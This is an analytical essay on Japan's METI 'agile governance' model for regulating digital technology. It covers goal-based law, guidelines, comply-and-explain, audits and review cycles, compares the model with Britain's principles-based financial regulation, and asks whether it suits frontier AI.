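# Agile Governance: Japan's Model for Regulating Digital Technology and Its Use Abroad

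## Why Japan's industry ministry set out to redesign regulation

Agile governance is a model of regulation that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out in three reports between 2020 and 2022. The state sets goals, such as safe roads or fair lending, and companies decide how to achieve them. Companies then explain publicly what they have done, and officials, companies and members of the public repeatedly review both the methods and the goals. METI defined the model in the glossary of its second report as one where "multiple stakeholders continuously and rapidly run cycles" of risk analysis, goal-setting, design, implementation, evaluation and improvement.

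Under the regulation METI wanted to replace, a legislature or ministry writes down in advance what each kind of business must do, inspectors check once a year or once a quarter, and an agency or court punishes whoever breaks the rules. In its first report, METI counted more than 240 Japanese laws of this type for particular trades and activities, not including the ordinances under them. The ministry thought these laws had suited a country where technology changed slowly, people gathered the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders. It argued that Japan was ceasing to be such a country.

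### Society 5.0

Since 2016, the Japanese government has used the term "Society 5.0" for a future society that closely integrates digital systems with the physical world to promote economic growth and solve social problems. Societies 1.0 to 4.0 were based on hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information, respectively. The core technology of Society 5.0 is the cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, which collects data from the physical world, analyses it and acts on that world.

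METI's third report uses a bank loan as an example of the change. In Society 4.0, the bank kept a customer's balance and repayment history on a computer, but an employee read the file and made the decision. In Society 5.0, a system uses far more data to estimate how likely the loan is to go bad, and it can reject the applicant before any employee has looked at the application. The bank decides faster and possibly more accurately, but it loses the person who might have noticed that a refusal was unfair. METI argued that people used to apply values such as privacy and fairness as they did the work, and that designers now have to build those values into the system, including ones that nobody knows how to measure.

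From the beginning, METI wanted to redesign regulation to promote economic growth as well as to address new risks. The second report cites a government estimate that AI and internet-connected devices would add 132 trillion yen to Japan's real GDP in 2030. It also cites a 2020 ranking of digital competitiveness that put Japan 27th of 63 economies, which METI blamed in part on a rigid regulatory framework. The first report says the law should support economic development "and not stand in the way of innovative technologies and services".

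### What METI thought had gone wrong

The first problem METI identifies is that detailed rules go out of date. Japan's Installment Sales Act, for example, set a uniform ceiling on credit from card companies, based on factors such as income and household size. Card companies had since learned to score each customer from purchase histories, which might control bad debt just as well, but the fixed formula hindered this method. Safety laws for industrial plants were likewise written for inspectors who looked at equipment and tapped it with a hammer, although sensors could now detect faults too slight for a person to notice. Software that learns is also hard to regulate, because its behaviour changes with the data it receives, so testing and approving it once is not enough. Another problem is that digital services cross the boundaries between industries. An app that sells one ticket for trains,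 buses and taxis also handles payments and personal data, and several government departments each oversee part of it.

Noriyuki Yanagawa, the economist who chaired METI's expert group, doubted that lawmakers would rewrite such rules as fast as they became outdated, though in principle they could. In his preface to the first report, he suggested that Japan is slow to revise laws because of a strong wish to make them "without committing any mistakes".

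Periodic inspection has a related weakness. Inspectors learn the state of a plant or a set of accounts on the day they visit, and a fault that develops a week later can persist until the next visit, even where sensors could have reported it at once. Software is even harder to inspect, because an outsider can seldom tell quickly from the source code what a program does. METI cited Volkswagen, which installed a program that lowered its cars' emissions readings during tests and escaped detection for about six years. But the example also counts against agile governance, because the company was the one deceiving inspectors, and under agile governance officials would rely more on companies' own accounts of themselves. Later in the same report, METI conceded that companies that police themselves have conflicts of interest, so the state must require suitable disclosure and give them reasons to be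 honest.

Blame is also hard to assign. Japanese civil and criminal law mostly holds people responsible when they acted on purpose or carelessly, which presupposes that someone could have foreseen the harm. METI pointed to research on pricing software in which several firms each design a program to maximise their own profit, the programs react to one another, and prices settle above the level that any program would have set alone. Nobody planned this, and it is hard to say which designer was careless. Punishing one of them would teach the others little about what precautions to take. A firm that cannot predict when it will be blamed also has a motive to conceal what went wrong, which METI regarded as a serious obstacle to improving the system afterwards.

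A government can sometimes legislate for conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but its officials cannot enforce that law in another country without its government's consent. Domestic companies then have obligations that foreign competitors may escape. When rules differ between countries, smaller firms have particular difficulty operating abroad.

Much of this arises because companies know more about their own systems than officials do. Yanagawa said that this gap is old, and that regulators of international banking had long written rules on the assumption that banks understand their own business best. Digital technology widened the gap. It also gave companies' staff the new task of translating statutes written in ordinary language into program code, which now directs much of what a company does. Yanagawa returned to the theme in February 2022 in a talk to a study group of the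 Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body. According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022), he argued that lawmakers could make up for what they do not know by letting the private sector take the lead on guidelines, though he granted that nobody can enforce such guidelines in court. He also warned that a law based on one company's rules or information could give that company a monopoly.

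Officials who lack information can let companies regulate themselves or compel them to hand the information over, so the knowledge gap does not by itself favour self-regulation. At the third meeting of METI's expert group, in October 2019, a member objected that only government has the power to pull information back once too much of it has gathered in private hands, and that the draft had lost sight of that power (METI, *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会（第 3回） 議事要旨*, 2019). The published report proposes to "oblige or incentivize" disclosure, which leaves open whether companies would be compelled to disclose.

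METI supported its diagnosis with cases like these, which are good evidence that some laws had become outdated but weaker evidence about the rest of the 240. They also do not show that a faster legislature or better-equipped inspectors would have failed. METI did not conclude that markets could replace the state. Customers rarely know how a company processes their data, and they may have no alternative where one company dominates. Online reviews give the public more influence than it once had, but they also spread false accusations. METI therefore proposed to combine the state, companies and the public, hoping that each would make up for the others' failings.

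### Governance for, of and by innovation

METI summed up what the new model should achieve in three phrases that differ by a preposition.

- *Governance for innovation* means changing the law so that it does not block useful new services. A Japanese act that took effect in June 2018, for instance, made it clearly legal for people to rent out rooms in their homes, which the old hotel law had left uncertain.
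- *Governance of innovation* means controlling the risks that new services bring. METI's examples include Facebook, which a former employee accused in 2021 of knowing that its services could do harm and putting profit first.
- *Governance by innovation* means using new technology to do the work of oversight, as when video platforms use AI to find uploads that infringe copyright.

The first two aims conflict. Removing rules to help new businesses gives the state less control over new risks, while writing a detailed rule for each new risk slows those businesses down. METI argued that debating whether to have more or less regulation is no longer useful when detailed codes of conduct have stopped working at all. In its view, a law that states only the goal can set strict requirements for the result while leaving the method flexible. This works only if someone can check the result, which METI's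 own account of inspection suggests will often be difficult.

When METI asked for public comments on its third report in spring 2022, one respondent objected that the slogan's three phrases put innovation first, although innovation is a means and the well-being of individuals is the purpose of Society 5.0. METI replied in *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* (2022), a Japanese summary of the comments and its answers, that it did not treat innovation as the highest goal either, and that the final goals were people's happiness and freedom. The second report supports this reply, since it ranks happiness and liberty above everything else and places economic growth one level below, next to human rights. But the objection had some basis. Few decisions are made at such a general level, and in the third report METI also wanted the government to include creating a better environment for innovation in the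 definition of its own purpose.

### The Study Group and its three reports

Japan hosted the G20 in 2019, and that June the G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy endorsed "governance innovation". This prompted METI to set up its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, as the ministry explained in an announcement reproduced in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*. The Study Group first met on 27 August 2019, according to METI's minutes, *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会（第 1回） 議事要旨* (2019). Yanagawa, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and George Shishido, a law professor at the same university, was vice-chair. Hiroki Habuka, a METI official, led the drafting of all three reports.

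An early version of the first report came out in January 2020 at a conference of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J Referenced in Government of Japan Report on Governance Innovation* (2020). METI published the finished text, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, on 13 July 2020. The report set out the diagnosis and the three aims. It divided governance into three stages, making rules, monitoring compliance and enforcing the rules, and argued for a larger role for companies and the public at each.

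The model takes its name from the second report, which METI released as a draft on 19 February 2021 and in final form on 30 July 2021. The main addition was the claim that goals change as well as methods, because what counts as privacy or acceptable safety depends on technology and people's values. Checking only whether a company has met its original target would therefore miss these changes. Hiroshi Nakagawa, an information scientist who later joined the Study Group, highlighted this feature in a May 2021 technical report, describing a design in which evaluating how rules are working can change how they are applied and, in some cases, the goals behind them.

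Readers had asked METI how to run such a system in practice, so its third report, *Agile Governance Update* (2022), set out practical steps, examples and proposed incentives for companies, officials and citizens. The report is dated 31 January 2022, but METI took public comments on the draft from 3 March to 28 April and published the revised text on 8 August.

Meanwhile, the Study Group grew from 13 members to 37. Much of the group consisted of academics, lawyers and people from companies such as NEC, NTT Communications and the online marketplace Mercari. By 2022 the lead counsel of Airbnb Japan was also a member, and the group's third report presented the home-sharing law as a success. The membership list includes no consumer organisation, even though the model depends on the public taking part as an equal.

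### Soft law, hard law and frontier AI

*Hard law* consists of binding rules that a regulator or court can enforce with a fine, the loss of a licence or an order to stop. *Soft law* covers guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty, although customers, investors or business partners may still insist on them. In agile governance, a statute states the goal and guidelines suggest ways to reach it. According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021), Hirofumi Sugano, a METI official, told the study group in February 2021 that he expected a move to goal-based law to open a gap between the law and daily operations, and non-binding guidelines and standards to fill it.

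Members of the Study Group disagreed from early on about how much hard law would remain in this arrangement, and lawyers could endorse "agile governance" while meaning very different things by it. At the October 2019 meeting, one member predicted that the new model would have only voluntary norms in advance and would deal with problems after they occurred. Shishido, however, wrote in his preface to the first report that the group was "not aiming merely for the easing of regulations", and he expected general civil and criminal law to matter more as industry-specific rules receded.

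*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. METI's reports mostly discuss other systems, such as those used for credit scoring, medical images, self-driving cars and construction equipment that stops when someone enters the work area. The last report appeared a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To deal with uncertainty, the third report recommends that societies "tolerate failures, and keep learning". That is reasonable advice for a lending system, where mistakes affect one customer at a time and the bank can correct them, but it is less obviously reasonable for a general-purpose model that millions of people start using at once, or that could help someone carry out a serious attack.

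Does a model of regulation that relies on learning from its failures suit frontier AI, where systems change within months and some failures may be too large to learn from? Does agile governance change how binding law works, or does it mainly give governments a justification for leaving the rules non-binding?

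## Goals in law, methods left to companies

Under the design that METI published in 2020, a company that misses the goal set in the statute breaks the law and can face penalties. The guidelines are not binding, so a company can use a method from them or devise its own. Either way, it undergoes a check whose strictness depends on the risk.

The 2020 design therefore contains hard law and soft law. The hard law constrains companies more when lawmakers write the goal precisely and when someone can tell that a company has missed it.

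### From a speed limit to an accident rate

METI illustrated the change with road traffic. A speed limit suits human drivers, who can read a speedometer, and police officers, who can measure speed from the roadside. For a self-driving car, the law could instead require the manufacturer to keep the accident risk below X per cent and make the car respond within Y milliseconds. The manufacturer would decide which sensors to fit, how far apart to keep the cars and when to slow down.

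METI left the accident risk (X) and the response time (Y) blank. To set X, lawmakers would also have to define an accident and decide whether the risk is per trip or per kilometre. If the average trip is ten kilometres, the same percentage is about ten times stricter per trip than per kilometre. Setting Y would fix part of the method for preventing crashes, because a car that keeps a longer distance from the one in front may be safe with slower reactions.

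Japan's guidelines for self-driving vehicles, issued in September 2018, require that automated driving cause no "reasonably predictable and preventable" accident under the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the car. The ten requirements that follow, on matters such as cybersecurity, data recorders and the information given to users, are all qualitative rather than numerical. METI praised the guidelines as an example of goal-based regulation because manufacturers can satisfy them with many combinations of technology.

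The binding law is more detailed than these guidelines. Japan amended two road laws in 2019 to allow cars that drive themselves under set conditions while a person stays ready to take over. That person may use a phone, but only if the car is properly maintained, the conditions are met and the person can take control immediately. Carmakers also need a permit from the transport minister before they send certain software updates to cars already on the road. METI commended these provisions too, although they prescribe conduct and require approval in advance.

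### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a 30 mph limit a *rule* and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed a *standard*. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, uses these examples to show how wording gives people more or less discretion (Black, 2010, *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*). Lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed under a rule, while a regulator or court decides much of it afterwards under a standard.

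Louis Kaplow's 1992 article on rules and standards, which METI cites, compares the effort each requires. Rules take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the right answer for many situations, while standards take more effort to apply, because every driver, company and judge has to work it out again. Rules therefore take less effort overall when the same situation comes up very often, and standards take less when situations are rare or vary a lot. METI also drew on *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a research paper for the British government, and concluded that Japan should prefer goal-based law "as a basic policy".

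Kaplow's argument only partly supports METI. Car journeys happen millions of times in similar ways, and so do credit decisions, which favours rules. The speed of technical change favours METI's approach, since a rule that officials must rewrite every two years no longer saves effort. METI's comparison of rule-based and goal-based law also treats two separate choices as one. Lawmakers can regulate either conduct or results, and they can do either precisely or loosely.

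| | Regulates conduct | Regulates results |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Drive at no more than 30 mph | Keep accident risk below X per cent |
| **Open** | Drive at a reasonable speed | Cause no reasonably predictable and preventable accident |

The two goals on the right fail in different ways. With a precise target, a manufacturer knows whether it complies, but it can also game the target. Black cites research showing that British hospitals found ways to "hit the target and miss the point" when central government set them numerical targets. Goals such as treating customers fairly are much harder to game, but a company may not learn what they require until it is in trouble.

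METI acknowledged that open-ended goals have drawbacks. Officials gain wide discretion, so companies cannot easily tell what is prohibited. Firms without specialist staff struggle to prove compliance, and some companies will do too much while others do too little. But an open-ended goal also lets officials expect more of a company whose mistakes would affect many people than of a small firm with little influence.

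In its first report, METI argued for writing goals into law partly because safety, privacy and fair competition would not change significantly even as technology did. The second report describes goals that shift. The two positions are compatible if the statute keeps the word "privacy" and someone other than the legislature keeps updating its meaning, but then whoever updates it decides much of what the binding law requires.

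### Guidelines between the statute and the code

In METI's design, much of that updating happens in the guidelines. An engineer cannot program a car to respect "safety" without knowing what to measure, and METI wanted "intermediate norms" to specify this. These could be ordinary text, a system design or even sample source code. Officials would convene a wide group, including companies, users, academics and auditors, to discuss the norms, and would sometimes certify companies that follow them. METI called this *co-regulation*, because the state sets the goal and private parties write the detail.

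Japan already had examples in product safety. Under the laws on electrical appliances and gas equipment, the state used to specify the size, shape and materials of each item. Ministerial ordinances now set only essential safety performance requirements, and manufacturers can use published industrial standards to judge whether they meet them. A company can now use a new material without waiting for an ordinance to cover it.

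The legal basis of such guidance varies. Japan's Banking Act provides for certified self-regulatory bodies. By contrast, the rules for connecting banks' systems to outside apps came from a committee of the bankers' association in which the government took part, and had no direct basis in statute. In METI's view, guidelines written by government fit more clearly into the legal system and make legal action against violators more likely, while private groups know the technology better and can revise their guidelines faster.

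Voluntary guidelines can become compulsory in practice. If the goal is open-ended and the penalty serious, a small company will copy the guideline because that is safest, and an official judging the company will probably use the same document. METI warned that guidelines applied as though they were law could hinder innovation just as the old rules had.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's main financial regulator, addressed this problem by "confirming" guidance written by industry bodies. It promised that a firm following the guidance could cite it in its defence, and that the FSA would not use a departure from the guidance against a firm. Black notes that this protection fell short of formal immunity. She also argues that such flexibility depends on enforcement, because firms will demand detailed rules for their own protection if a regulator punishes every minor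 breach.

### Credit checks by pledge and review

Consumer credit is an example of this approach where the result is easier to measure. In March 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill to let card companies use their own data-based methods instead of the Installment Sales Act's fixed formula, under an arrangement METI called "pledge and review".

The company first describes its scoring method and the internal controls that will make sure staff use it properly. The METI minister must certify the method before the company relies on it. The company then periodically reports how many customers pay late. If its screening is clearly poor, officials can order improvements or withdraw the certificate.

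This gives a company more freedom than a fixed formula, but less than the phrase "methods left to companies" suggests, because officials examine the method as well as the result. A limit on card lending exists to stop people from borrowing more than they can afford, but the late-payment rate measures this only indirectly, since some customers pay on time by cutting back on food or borrowing elsewhere. A lender could also improve its figures by turning away whole groups of applicants, which would look like success unless officials checked who was being refused.

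### Comply and explain

When officials no longer prescribe the method, they need another way to find out what a company is doing. METI adapts a practice that listed companies already knew from Japan's Corporate Governance Code. Under the code's "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows a principle or says why it has not. For example, a company with fewer independent directors than the code recommends can keep its board as it is and give its reasons.

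METI proposed that companies "comply *and* explain". When there are many ways to meet a goal, outsiders learn very little from a company's statement that it has complied. The company should therefore explain how its system meets the goal and how it detects, reviews and controls risks, and it should keep taking feedback. A maker of self-driving cars might publish its accident rate, the roads and weather in which it measured that rate, and what it changed after each crash.

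In 2022 METI supported the change by citing a survey on the governance code from ministry material of May 2018. Half of the responding companies said they were thinking of complying as far as possible rather than explaining, and 28 per cent said they complied only formally and had yet to put some measures into practice. METI concluded that many companies were complying to avoid having to explain.

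The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence for this, since a company may prefer to comply because it agrees with the principle. The 28 per cent figure is stronger evidence, because these companies admitted that their compliance was partly a formality. But it also raises a doubt about METI's remedy, since a company that treats compliance as a formality can do the same with its explanations, filling pages with general statements about its commitment to safety.

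Companies are therefore likely to explain themselves well only if they have a reason to be candid and a reader can challenge what they say. METI suggested that the law could require disclosure or an outside audit for matters of "a certain level of importance", but didn't specify which matters those are. For other matters, it hoped that markets would reward openness, for example through benchmarks that tie a company's access to finance to its trustworthiness. It feared that requiring companies to disclose everything would cost too much and slow innovation. "Comply and explain" is thus a legal duty in some cases and an expectation in others.

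METI asked companies to explain themselves in order to build trust. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that regulation by broad principles can help create trust, but works only if the core of that trust already exists. If she is right, comply and explain will work best in industries where regulators and companies already deal honestly with each other, and worst where a regulator most needs the information.

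### From self-check to external audit

METI listed several ways to check what a company reports about itself. The company can use a self-check or its internal auditors, or its peers can review it. An accountant can run specific tests the parties have agreed on, or an independent third party can review or fully audit the company. METI wanted the choice to depend on how much trust a situation requires and how much it matters to society. A self-check might be enough for a low-risk service, while a regulator might want an outside auditor for a dangerous one.

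Source code is difficult to read, and METI also saw risks to trade secrets and fundamental rights if officials inspected it themselves. It was more hopeful about live data, since a financial regulator could connect to a bank's systems and check the figures when needed, without waiting for a report. But METI warned that constant official access to detailed private data could become surveillance.

Auditors also need suitable standards to audit against, which METI lists as one of five elements of assurance. An open goal does not provide such standards, so auditors will tend to use the guidelines. This is another way "non-binding" guidelines can become compulsory.

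For AI, these standards were still immature three years after METI's first report. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from a University of Tokyo study group, describes the problems. Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI at the time, though auditors could examine an AI system if, for example, a company used it to prepare its accounts. Other AI audits were voluntary. The obstacles listed in the paper include a shortage of qualified auditors, companies' lack of reasons to submit to an audit, and the difficulty of setting performance standards. Even a check for unfair bias requires the parties to agree beforehand on what fairness means.

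### How many trials a rare harm needs

Even if lawmakers write a precise goal and hire a competent auditor, the auditor has to establish that the failure rate is below the limit. This takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that a car fails in any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

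(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

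A manufacturer could run 30,000 trials, but to show that it had met a goal of fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, it would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 40 kilometres per hour would take more than eight years to drive that far. Strictly, the count would also restart after any software update that could affect safety, so the frequent revision that agile governance encourages makes such proof harder to obtain.

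The trials also have to resemble real use. An auditor can learn little about how a car drives in snow from thirty thousand trips on dry motorways. If the software can detect a test, as Volkswagen's did, a clean record may be no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

Credit is a much easier case. If 2 per cent of a lender's 100,000 customers pay late, the margin of error on that rate is about a tenth of a percentage point. Late payments are common enough for officials to notice quickly when a scoring method gets worse, and a mistaken loan does limited damage in the meantime.

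For rare harms, regulators have to rely on other evidence. They can count near misses, which happen more often than crashes, run simulations, or examine how the company designed and tested the system. These can be useful, but each requires an argument, based on the details of the system, that the evidence predicts the harm. Officials then end up judging methods, which goal-based law was supposed to leave to the company. In 2022 METI acknowledged that detailed rules might suit cases with an extremely high risk of accidents, such as nuclear power plants. The difficulty of measuring rare harms suggests a wider exception, for any harm too serious to let happen often enough to measure, including catastrophic harm from AI.

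### Britain's experience with principles in finance

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), tried a similar approach before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2007, Black, Hopper and Band, in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, described the FSA as the leader in the field and noted its plan to rely more on broad principles and less on detailed rules. The FSA had 11 principles for businesses, including one requiring firms to treat their customers fairly. It also still had several thousand pages of rules, and European law limited how many it could remove.

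The FSA's reasons resemble METI's. It said that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products, that principles would last longer as markets changed, and that senior managers and small firms could understand them. It also expected firms to focus more on the purpose of the rules and less on their wording. Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in London's competition with New York for financial business, and politicians pressed the FSA to regulate lightly.

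After the crisis, many people blamed the approach for trusting banks to behave responsibly. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that supervisors had made sure banks had procedures and systems in place and left managers to make sensible decisions. The FSA was meant to give Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, "close and continuous" supervision, but its contact with the bank was remote and occasional.

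The FSA kept its principles but changed how it supervised large banks. It increased supervisory staff by 30 per cent, and supervisors began to question banks' business models as well as their procedures. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25. It started to describe itself as "outcomes-focused", a phrase similar to METI's "goal-based".

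Defenders of principles point out that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either, so the form of the rules may not have been what mattered. Black develops this point by distinguishing a regulator's rulebook from its daily practice. A regulator can have broad principles and supervise lazily, or have detailed rules and still focus on results. Her example, drawn from work by the legal scholar Cristie Ford, is the securities regulator in British Columbia, which could not introduce principles into its rulebook but took a more principles-based approach to monitoring and enforcement.

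Black also argues that the FSA was perhaps "not principles based enough". She cites its programme on treating customers fairly, which applied to ordinary consumers but not to the large banks' wholesale business. Firms had to show that they were achieving six outcomes, from designing a product to dealing with customers after a sale. They also had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. When firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as proof, the FSA objected that people can be satisfied with an unsuitable product they do not understand. Cases that rested on principles alone rose from 30 to 44 per cent of the FSA's enforcement actions between 2006/07 and 2007/08.

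The programme shows that a regulator can supervise intrusively using one broad principle. It is weaker evidence that such supervision protects people, because Black does not measure whether customers got better products, and the government that took office in 2010 still criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to consumers. If every failure is explained by saying that the regulator should have applied the approach more fully, no failure can count as evidence against it.

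Still, critics and defenders largely agree about what went wrong in bank supervision: officials accepted what banks said about themselves without checking it closely enough. This matters for METI's design, which relies on companies because they know more than officials do. In Britain, relying on companies required more supervisors, with enough expertise to dispute a bank's judgement of its own risks. METI did say that regulators, prosecutors and courts should build digital expertise. Without it, they could not tell whether a company had met the goal or had only explained itself well.

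## Two review cycles and a new division of roles

When a law states only the goal, someone has to keep checking whether a company's method works and whether the goal still makes sense. In its second and third reports, METI described a process for doing both and divided the work among companies, officials and the public.

### From analysing risks to improving the system

The process starts before a system is built. METI wants whoever is responsible for the system, whether a company, a ministry or a community group, to study the conditions it will operate in, including laws, markets and other organisations' systems, and the risks that follow from them. They then set goals. METI advises them to do this by listing everyone the system affects, working out the good and bad effects on each, and deciding how to balance them.

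The next step is design, which covers the software, rules such as contracts and privacy policies, and the choice of staff to monitor the system and handle complaints. METI's example is an online marketplace with six goals. To protect customers' privacy, the marketplace builds safeguards into the software from the start and appoints a chief privacy officer. To keep competition between sellers fair, it designs a fair ranking algorithm and publishes the main factors that decide a seller's rank.

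While the system runs, the company monitors it, with live data where possible, and accounts for it publicly under "comply and explain". People harmed by the system need a way to complain and get a remedy. METI adds that staff must be able to speak without fear of retaliation, because managers cannot fix problems they don't hear about. Finally, companies, users and others evaluate the results, using methods and criteria they worked out together, and the company improves the system.

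### Two loops instead of one

METI draws this process as two loops. In the *inner cycle*, people check whether the system is meeting its goals and redesign it if it is not. In the *outer cycle*, they reanalyze conditions and risks and check whether the goals are still right, so a system that meets its current goals can still need to change.

The inner cycle is roughly plan-do-check-act, a routine managers have long used to improve quality. They plan a process, run it, check the results and act on what they find. In a talk transcribed on the website SayIt, Habuka said this routine is not enough "because the environment, risks, and goals are continuously changing". METI therefore added the outer cycle and expected companies to account for themselves to outsiders. It borrowed the word "agile" from software development, where teams usually plan, build and test in rounds of a week to a month,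 but it expected governance rounds to take longer and involve more people.

The outer cycle is less new than the comparison suggests. METI notes that organisations that follow ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, already reassess their risks and update their objectives periodically. The more distinctive part of METI's proposal is that people outside the organisation should help revise its goals.

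Some members of the Study Group disliked the idea that goals change with technology. According to METI's *第13回 Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 議事要旨* (2021), the minutes of a January 2021 meeting, one member found the draft too passive about the changes that technology brings and wanted people to judge them by universal values such as freedom and happiness. Another comment, based on a recent discussion with Europeans, was that European readers might find it strange for a new technology to change a society's goals.

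In its third report, METI separated goals by how quickly they change. Constitutional values develop slowly, through wide debate, while the practical goals of a service such as drone delivery can change quickly. But METI also expected that values formed among the few people involved in one service would spread upwards and change the higher values more often than they do now. If so, a small group discussing one product could influence what privacy means for everyone, so it matters a great deal who is in the group.

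### A bank's lending algorithm

METI mentions automated lending only briefly, but a hypothetical bank shows how the two cycles would work. Suppose the bank uses software to decide on small personal loans. The main risks it sees are lending to people who cannot repay and refusing people who can. It sets three goals. No more than 2 per cent of borrowers should pay late, applicants with similar finances should get similar decisions, and anyone the software refuses should be able to learn why and have an employee review the decision.

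After six months, 3 per cent of borrowers are paying late, which triggers an inner review. The bank's risk staff discover that the software learned from records from a period of low unemployment. They retrain it on newer records and make smaller loans until the rate falls. Then the complaints desk notices that bank staff reverse 30 per cent of the refusals that freelancers contest, but only 5 per cent of those that salaried applicants contest. The software has been treating uneven income as low income, so the bank gives it a full year of account balances. In both cases, the bank changes the system but keeps its goals.

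A year later, the bank is meeting all three goals, but five other lenders have bought the same software and all six now refuse the same people. No lender would discover this in an inner review, because each sees only its own decisions. A debt advice centre might notice and alert the financial regulator, which could then bring together the lenders, the software company and groups that represent borrowers. They might add the goal that anyone the software refuses can get an independent assessment from at least one lender, and revise the guidelines to match. The lenders would then redesign their systems and start a new inner cycle.

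An outer review like this is harder to start than an inner one. Late payments cost the bank money, so it has a reason to act on them, but it loses little when its competitors refuse the same people. METI recommends revisiting goals "periodically or as conditions require", but does not set an interval, make anyone responsible for starting the review or say who decides if the participants disagree.

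The outer cycle also gives a company a way to excuse failure. The bank could respond to its 3 per cent late-payment rate by arguing that the economy has worsened and the target should be 3 per cent. It might be right, since recessions make more people pay late, but somebody other than the bank should judge that. METI partly guards against this by treating the goals in law as a minimum, so the bank can relax its own targets but not below the statutory goal. This minimum protects borrowers only if the statute is reasonably precise.

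### Who does what

A diagram in METI's third report describes companies as moving "from rule-taker to rule-maker" and government as moving "from rule-setter to facilitator". Individuals and communities, previously treated mainly as beneficiaries, become participants who evaluate what companies and officials do.

Companies have the central role because they build the systems and hold most of the data. They set their own goals, write and monitor their own rules, and explain them publicly. METI expects corporate legal departments, which have traditionally reviewed contracts, to work with product teams on designing rules. Smaller firms would do as much as their size and risks justify.

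As a "facilitator," the state brings people together, builds shared infrastructure and gives companies reasons to monitor themselves honestly. Legislatures still set minimum goals, and authorities still enforce them. At the January 2021 meeting, however, a member told METI that the draft explained the role of companies but not yet that of government. The member mentioned Twitter's suspension of Donald Trump's account that month and expected people to keep debating whether governments should intervene in such cases, a question the term "facilitator" does not settle.

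The public can evaluate companies and officials by voting, buying, writing reviews, commenting on policy or working on open-source software. METI cites Kakogawa, a city in Hyogo Prefecture that in 2020 became the first in Japan to adopt Decidim, an online platform where residents discuss policy. It also cites a plan by Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent, to build a high-tech district in Toronto. The company dropped the plan in May 2020 after residents objected to how it would collect and manage their data. METI attributes the decision to the objections, but Sidewalk Labs blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic, so the case is weak evidence of the public's power.

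METI concedes that ordinary users can judge an app's screens but rarely the algorithm behind them. It suggests offering them simulations. A bank, for example, could let applicants change the income or debt on a test application and see whether the decision changes. This would help an applicant understand one refusal but would not reveal that six lenders were refusing the same people.

### Foundations of trust

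Nobody can inspect every system they depend on. A combined travel app, for example, may rely on other organisations to identify passengers, match them with vehicles and take payment. METI therefore proposed "foundations of trust", shared systems reliable enough for companies to use without examining them every time.

Digital identity is one such system. Another is a base registry, an official record of people, companies, land, buildings or qualifications that many services can consult. In December 2021, the Japanese cabinet approved a plan that included developing both. METI arranges shared systems in layers. Some serve a single sector, such as healthcare, and others perform one function across several sectors. The broadest layer supports all of them and includes identity, registries and payment platforms.

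A lender could use digital identity to confirm who is applying and a land registry to confirm that the applicant owns the house offered as security. But because lenders share the registry, an error about who owns the house would mislead every lender that relies on it. One correction would fix the error for all of them, provided someone has the duty to make it. At the January 2021 meeting, a member warned METI that dividing responsibility between a shared platform and the services built on it could leave nobody responsible.

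### Governance of governance

Someone also has to decide which risks to handle through law and which to leave to companies, markets or shared infrastructure. METI calls this *governance of governance*. METI's example divides the work into four parts:

- The law sets the level of the goals.
- Companies choose how to achieve them.
- Customers, individuals and communities continually rate what the companies do.
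- Where cooperation works better than competition, government or a neutral organisation brings people together to build infrastructure.

METI would adjust this division of roles to the level of risk. Something as dangerous as a nuclear plant would have detailed legal rules, while low-risk technology would often have no specific regulation. Where customers cannot tell whether a company is meeting its goals, as is likely with a lending algorithm, a neutral institution could certify the company. METI also wants people to keep reviewing the division of roles. For example, if six lenders refuse the same applicants, those applicants cannot put pressure on a lender by going elsewhere, and the regulator may have to take over a task that was left to the market.

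METI divides roles this way for each function, such as identity checks or payments, because companies combine functions into new services in ways that officials cannot predict. A service provider would answer only for the functions it supplies, and could rely on what other providers say about theirs.

Whoever divides the tasks has considerable power, because the division determines how much binding law remains. METI expected companies to help lead the discussion because they know more about the technology. It also wanted the discussion to be neutral, which is hard for companies when the subject is how far they should regulate themselves.

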